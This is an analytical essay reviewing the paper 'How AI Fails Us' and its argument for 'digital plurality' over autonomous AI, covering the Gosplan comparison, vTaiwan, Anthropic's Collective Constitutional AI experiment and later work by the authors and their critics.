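This is decent evidence that good reasoning resembles a discussion. But the discussion takes place inside one machine, which weakens the inference that a machine working alone must lack the benefits of society. Calling it "social" may also be an overstatement, because strengthening the feature made the model check its work much more often, and people can check their work alone.

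Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, keep the social theory but are much more comfortable with autonomous agents. All three are now affiliated with Google, the parent company of one of the laboratories the 2021 paper criticized. They expect agents to copy themselves, hand out subtasks and recombine the results, in societies of mostly non-biological minds. To keep these societies safe, they propose "institutional alignment", which relies on roles and rules more than on the virtue of each agent, as a court relies on the separate roles of judge and jury. People would stay in the loop, and public AI systems would audit private ones.

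In 2021, Siddarth and colleagues wanted AI systems to be embedded in human norms, law and politics, which involves more than exchange among machines. They wanted this partly on ethical grounds and partly because they expected such systems to work better. The Navier–Stokes result counts against that expectation, because the agents needed no living people except a small staff to reach the answer.

### OpenAI and the Soviet planners

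If autonomy can work, the case against it depends more on who controls the machines. The paper compares OpenAI with Gosplan, the Soviet state planning agency. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI came to about $6.7 million per employee. Siddarth and colleagues say that Soviet investment in 1975, divided by Gosplan's staff, was "roughly the same". They infer that few groups so small have ever directed so much capital.

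"How AI Fails Us" gives no source for its ratio of Gosplan employees to Soviet investment, and it states neither number. For the comparison with OpenAI to hold, Gosplan must have had 150 employees for every billion dollars of Soviet investment, or 30,000 if investment was $200 billion. The OpenAI side of the comparison is also doubtful. Microsoft announced the $1 billion in July 2019, ten months before GPT-3 appeared, as an investment in OpenAI's work as a whole, not as the budget of one language model, and OpenAI did not have to spend it in a single year.

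Money per employee is a poor measure of central power. An investment firm with 50 staff and $5 billion directs $100 million per employee without having the power of a planning ministry. Gosplan had that power because its plans covered most of the Soviet economy and enterprises had no alternative. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI was less than a thousandth of what American businesses invest in a year.

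The sums have grown a great deal since. In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares worth about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Divided among 12,000 employees, that would be about $6.7 million each.

Siddarth and colleagues rewrite OpenAI's mission statement, replacing artificial general intelligence with "universal central planning" and highly autonomous systems with "a centralized command economy run by a technocratic elite". Weyl had used similar language in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Glen Weyl on Pluralism, Radical Markets, and Social Technology*. He described "synthetic technocracy", a label he borrowed from the computer game *Civilization VI*, as a future in which AI produces abundance through a kind of computer-assisted central planning. He associated it with Sam Altman and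 many people in the Chinese Communist Party.

"How AI Fails Us" treats a system that does the work as if it also planned the work. But a system that does most economically valuable work could still take its orders from millions of customers, as an electricity company does. Treating it as a planner would be fair if one supplier controlled so much of the work that it could decide which orders to accept.

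Siddarth and colleagues also say that central control is an illusion. Soviet planners never had enough local information, so people lower down made many of the real decisions. If so, the danger in AI is less that a central planner will succeed than that one will fail on a large scale while nobody else has the means to correct the mistake.

The paper cites Weyl's 2019 essay *Why I Am Not a Technocrat* for such failures. It does not address *Contra Weyl on Technocracy*, a reply the blogger Scott Alexander had already published. The dispute matters here because "technocracy" can mean reliance on formal methods or rule by a small group, and either can exist without the other. Wharton's course system is highly formal, yet it gives students nearly equal budgets. An executive who decides by instinct may use no formal method and answer to nobody. One can therefore argue against concentrated power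 in AI by objecting to unaccountable rule, without objecting to formal methods.

### Rival companies and open models

Another objection is that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete. A customer who dislikes one company's model can buy another's, whereas people living under a Soviet plan could not switch to a different one. Every large firm plans internally, and a market economy contains many such firms.

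Siddarth and colleagues call the AI race between China and the West a false one, because on either side a small technical elite would control resources and decisions. They compare China's social credit system, which can restrict access to schooling and transport, with the opaque software that Western firms use to decide on jobs, loans and insurance. That comparison leaves out differences in what people can do about a bad decision. An American who is refused a loan can try another lender or go to court, and voters can change the law. These remedies may be weak, but their strength depends on courts and legislatures, which can differ a lot between two countries with the same software.

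The race has also spread the technology in a way the paper did not predict. Chinese companies publish the weights of many models, the learned numbers needed to run them. American firms, including Airbnb and DoorDash, now use these models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, according to a congressional report that The Record described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The Republican committee chairs who issued the report consider this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work.

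Open weights let many people use and modify a model but don't give them the money to train the next one, so the concern about capital in "How AI Fails Us" remains valid. Selling shares to the public spreads ownership of a company like Anthropic, but its managers still decide what to build.

The Navier–Stokes episode shows how much such decisions can affect outsiders. OpenAI launched its effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later connected with the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. When its agents made progress on a related problem, staff reassigned other agents from the remaining Millennium Prize problems, and the proof was ready on 5 September. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. According to Live Science, company representatives said a similar effort would have cost a customer about $15 million. The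 mathematician Terence Tao warned that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas if a mere rumour can set off an effort on this scale. Competition between laboratories does not prevent that, and it was part of the cause here, since Alpöge works for Anthropic.

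## Digital plurality and the paper's reception

Siddarth and colleagues ask researchers and funders to support many approaches at once, within a framework of human rights. They refuse to name a single correct alternative to AEAI because one goal for all technology would repeat the centralization they object to. "Digital plurality resists pithy definition", they write, but they give it three principles. Complementarity means technology adds to what people and institutions can already do. Participation means the people a technology affects help decide what it is for. Mutualism means separate, decentralized projects build on one another, as when a search engine sends readers to Wikipedia and some of them become editors.

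These principles can conflict. A hospital may buy software that makes its doctors more accurate without asking doctors or patients what it should look for. *Participatory AI* (2025), which argues for a Scandinavian approach to designing AI, similarly criticizes earlier proposals to augment people for treating humans as end users and not as co-designers. The residents of a town could also vote to replace their bus drivers with self-driving buses. The vote would satisfy participation but violate complementarity, and the 2021 paper has no rule for choosing between them.

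### Work that already exists

The authors think digital plurality already exists in part, and they abbreviate the existing form AEDP. They sort it into three groups by how much of AEAI each one accepts:

| Group | What it accepts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Softening AEAI | Autonomous, human-like systems as necessary or likely | AI ethics, safety research, regulation, basic income, taxes on capital |
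| Rejecting one premise | Autonomy without competition, or competition without autonomy | AlphaFold and Drexler's AI services; data trusts and Copilot |
| Breaking with AEAI | Neither premise | Wikipedia, open-source code, citizen science, online deliberation |

Eric Drexler's "AI services" are many limited systems that each do a particular job, in place of one agent with its own goals. A data trust is a legal body that manages data on behalf of the people it came from.

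Siddarth and colleagues consider the first two groups insufficient. They argue that people who accept part of AEAI end up on the defensive, trying to contain a force that someone unscrupulous may release anyway, and that most of them offer no attractive direction of their own. They compare such efforts to diversifying the aristocracy of pre-revolutionary France. The comparison fits a programme to hire more varied engineers but not a tax on capital, because an aristocracy that loses its income also loses much of its power.

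"How AI Fails Us" grants that ethics work remains crucial while AEAI is powerful. This concession is more significant than it looks, because contributing to projects like Wikipedia does not stop a careless laboratory. If dangerous systems are possible, some people have to do defensive work, whatever else society funds.

Copilot has since moved from the complementary group to the autonomous one. In 2021 it suggested lines of code while a programmer typed. In 2025 GitHub added an agent that accepts a written task, works on it in the background and returns the finished changes for review. Better models made this possible without GitHub having to give up the original design. A funder who backs a complementary tool may therefore end up having funded its autonomous successor.

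### The history behind it

"How AI Fails Us" traces its alternative to cybernetics, the postwar study of feedback and control in machines and living things. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, the field's leading figure, warned against the thinking that the paper now finds in AI, and in 1956 Ross Ashby wrote of "amplifying intelligence". The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960 and then funded research towards it at ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Douglas Engelbart set up a laboratory to augment human intellect and in 1968 demonstrated windows and the mouse. Researchers at Xerox PARC, the copier company's laboratory in California, turned these ideas into the modern office computer, and Apple brought them to a mass market with the Macintosh in 1984.

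Several of the paper's historical details are wrong. It calls Engelbart one of Wiener's favourite grantees, but Licklider funded him. It dates Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* to 1954 but also places it five years before John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, which fits only the first edition of 1950. The paper also says the book criticized Turing's test, which is unlikely for the first edition because Turing published the test that same year. Xerox opened PARC in 1970, not 1969. The paper says Licklider funded ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, while running an office that he had left before ARPANET began in 1966.

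Licklider's office at ARPA also paid for the AI laboratories of McCarthy at Stanford and Marvin Minsky at MIT, so the two traditions had the same funder. A few military officials gave large sums to researchers they trusted, which is close to what "How AI Fails Us" criticizes about OpenAI. PARC depended on Xerox, which had grown rich from a near-monopoly on copiers. Technology that complements people can evidently come from concentrated funding, provided the funder spreads its money across different approaches, as ARPA did.

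### Recommendations

To promote complementarity, Siddarth and colleagues want developers to stop treating the automation of labour as a goal, evaluate how each new technology has affected jobs, and offset the harm with redistribution and better jobs. To promote participation, they want AI companies to pay for data and labour, ensure decent working conditions along their supply chains, and return technology built on public data to the public. A community whose data trained a model would share the profits and have a say in the model's design and use. To promote mutualism, companies would report how far a technology is likely to concentrate wealth and decision-making, alongside their environmental and social figures.

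The paper's abstract calls its recommendations concrete, but they don't specify amounts, deadlines or who would enforce them. One recommendation is to pay people for their data. If a company with $10 billion in revenue shared a tenth of it among a billion people whose writing had trained its models, each would receive $1. No one could negotiate for more alone, because losing one person's writing would hardly affect the model. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) takes the natural next step by proposing that people negotiate as groups. A group could also ask for something worth more than $1 per person, such as a veto over certain uses.

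"How AI Fails Us" proposes reporting on concentration, but it also warns about measures that become targets, and a company could improve its score by selling shares to the public. Evaluating jobs afterwards comes too late to help workers who have already lost theirs, though it could guide the next investment.

### Do the examples work?

"How AI Fails Us" concedes that it cannot give an empirical measure of what these projects are collectively worth. It says that existing research programmes don't try to measure this kind of value, and adds, "That is part of the point." It argues that there is enough scattered evidence to justify further engagement with the idea. That seems right for trial funding. But the paper also calls for funders to move money away from autonomous systems, and that requires some estimate of what the same money would achieve in each area.

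Some of the paper's evidence is weaker than it suggests. The paper credits Wikipedia with nearly half the value created by all Google searches, but the study it cites found only that Wikipedia links appeared on 67 to 84% of results pages for common and trending queries. This measures prominence, and a prominent link may be worth little to the person searching. The paper also reports that sensors run by Taiwanese citizens and businesses monitor the environment better than centralized ones. As its title indicates, the study cited for this combined official monitoring stations with large numbers of small sensors. It is therefore better evidence for mutualism than for replacing the official stations.

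The paper lists search engines and social networks among the technologies that grew out of alternative visions, but they are more awkward examples. Google's founders criticized advertising-funded search in 1998, and early social networks borrowed ideas from sociology, yet huge advertising companies came to dominate both fields. Siddarth and colleagues admit that it is debatable whether Google kept its founders' pledge, and they blame the harm from social networks on later optimization and advertising.

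But success itself helped concentrate power. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, so users gather in one place and its owner gains influence, whatever the founders believed. Wikipedia also gathers people in one place, but a nonprofit runs it and anyone may reuse the text. Ownership and licensing may explain the different outcomes better than the original visions. None of the three principles settles who should own a successful project.

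### vTaiwan

The paper's most ambitious example is Taiwan, where activists from the civic technology group g0v built vTaiwan, a process for discussing new laws online and in person. One of them, Audrey Tang, became the country's digital minister. Participants use Polis, software that lets people vote on one another's statements and groups people by how they vote. Polis has no reply button, which removes the usual means of quarrelling. In a 2015 discussion of Uber, participants who disagreed about the company came to agree on conditions such as insurance and licensed drivers, and the government later wrote rules along those lines.

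Siddarth and colleagues say that more than half of Taiwan's 24 million people have participated in vTaiwan and Join, a government platform for petitions and consultation. In *Plurality* (2024), Weyl and Tang write that vTaiwan alone had about 200,000 users at its peak, or roughly 1% of the population. Join must therefore account for nearly all of the 12 million, and a total that large probably includes people who did little more than visit the site.

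The book also reports that 80% of vTaiwan's 28 deliberations led to legislative action. The rate is impressive, but ministries might have passed similar rules anyway, and most of the topics were about regulating technology, where opinions are less fixed than on taxes or relations with China. The results also weren't binding. Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped create vTaiwan, told MIT Technology Review in 2018 that this was its big flaw. Join gives citizens a modest right to an answer, since the responsible ministry must respond to a petition with 5,000 signatures.

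### The experiment with Anthropic

Siddarth, who co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to help govern technology, took the same software to Anthropic, one of the leading AI laboratories. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", written principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes their experiment, which tested whether members of the public could write such a constitution.

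About 1,000 American adults contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers selected statements with broad support, merged and reworded them into principles for a constitution, and trained a model on it. They compared this model with one trained on a constitution written by Anthropic. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and performed as well as the other on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

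*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) sees this as a path to more democratic AI, but warns that it amounts to a kind of majority rule. That is a little harsh, because Huang and colleagues favoured statements with support across opinion groups. If one group contains 80% of participants and another 20%, a divisive statement supported by 90% of the large group and 10% of the small one gets 74% of the vote. A statement with 65% support in each group gets only 65%. Polis can instead multiply the two groups' support, which gives the divisive statement 0.09 and the shared one 0.42. This method protects a minority from principles it rejects, but doesn't get the minority's own principles adopted.

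It is less certain how much the principles contributed to the lower bias. When *C3AI* (2025) reviewed this research, nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution. The two models do differ in bias, but this does not show which of the public's statements produced the difference.

Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, also warns that people may supply the values while others keep control of the categories. In a project on public spaces that he analyses, participants suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. Participants then compared pairs of images and often gave a neutral answer, but majority voting converted their judgements into a training signal that had to rank one image above the other. The resulting model did better than the original in comparisons,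 but some of the disagreement had been lost. Mushkani asks whether participants can veto, appeal or revise a decision, or only express a view. He does not say that such methods fail.

By that standard the American participants had their say, but Anthropic decided whether to use their constitution. It later added one principle from the research to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, on respect for disability rights. In the terms of "How AI Fails Us", the experiment softens AEAI without changing who controls it. "How AI Fails Us" warned that such work can be "inadvertently harmful" if it makes the field look ethical. However, the public did influence a widely used model, which would hardly have been possible without the company's cooperation.

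Participation may also become more automated. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites the experiment and a project for delegating deliberation to AI representatives. Agents would make consultation far cheaper. But Siddarth and colleagues value deliberation partly because people revise their goals while talking to one another, and people who send agents don't take part in that conversation.

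### Later work by Weyl, Allen and Jordan

*Plurality*, which Weyl and Tang wrote with a community of contributors and released without copyright, defines plurality more precisely than the 2021 paper did, as technology for collaboration across social difference. It describes a trade-off in which a few similar people can collaborate deeply, while millions of strangers usually collaborate only in shallow ways, such as buying and selling. Technology makes progress when it allows deeper collaboration among more varied people. Funders can use this idea to decide what to look for, but they don't yet have a way to measure it.

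Allen turned to government in *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2024), which she wrote with several colleagues. The roadmap argues that regulators should not only manage risks but also invest heavily in public goods, public-sector staff and democracy. It includes a list of tasks for the state, which the earlier paper lacked. It also relies on regulation, which the earlier paper had listed among the insufficient remedies.

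Jordan was criticizing "human-imitative AI" before the joint paper, and *Participatory AI* takes up the phrase. In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025), he repeats that much of human intelligence is social and cultural in origin, and proposes an engineering discipline that combines computing and statistics with economics, so that designers consider social welfare from the start. Engineers in this field would design a whole market or service, including the incentives of the people in it, whereas today's AI researchers mostly design models.

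### Reception

Several people read the paper before publication, and the acknowledgements thank Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety, and Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance. It has since attracted little direct criticism in print, and AI safety researchers do not appear to have published a reply. Roli Mahajan, a journalist in Lucknow, wrote a favourable summary for the magazine *D+C Development and Cooperation*. She stresses the contrast between debate and central planning, and lists cryptocurrencies among the paper's examples of good practice. "How AI Fails Us" is in fact ambivalent about cryptocurrencies, praising the decentralizing vision behind them but saying elsewhere that the cryptocurrency business has "led to many harms".

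Some later work reaches similar conclusions without citing the paper. The closest is *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025). They identify six traps that talk of AGI makes worse, including the false impression that researchers share a goal and the exclusion of affected communities from setting it. They recommend more specific goals, a plurality of goals and wider inclusion, and suggest spreading computing power more evenly among research programmes. They do cite other research by James Evans, on scientific teams with little hierarchy and on the impact of outsiders, as evidence that pluralism helps discovery.

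Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also answer the objection, which applies equally to the 2021 paper, that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. They reply that people want AGI as a goal largely because it unifies the field, and pluralists oppose that unification. They cannot rule out that a careful definition would avoid the traps, but they doubt it would hold up against the hype. They point to reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

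Critics have attacked related ideas elsewhere. Acemoglu had already made his case for redirecting AI in *Forum*, a Boston Review debate from spring 2021, with ten sets of respondents, including his future co-author Crawford. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) objects to demands for broad public participation in decisions about AI. He considers such participation resource-intensive and partly redundant, and would prefer to make existing administration more democratic. His objection applies to digital plurality because citizens who have to deliberate about every system will soon stop taking part. It applies less to vTaiwan, which took up one bill or regulation at a time.

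Noahpinion's *Book review* of *Power and Progress*, the 2023 book by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, disputes that society can push entrepreneurs towards technology that augments people, and finds the book's historical examples weak support for the claim. ARPA's public funding of Engelbart is a better example because it did produce such technology, but Engelbart was a willing researcher, not a company with a profitable plan to automate.
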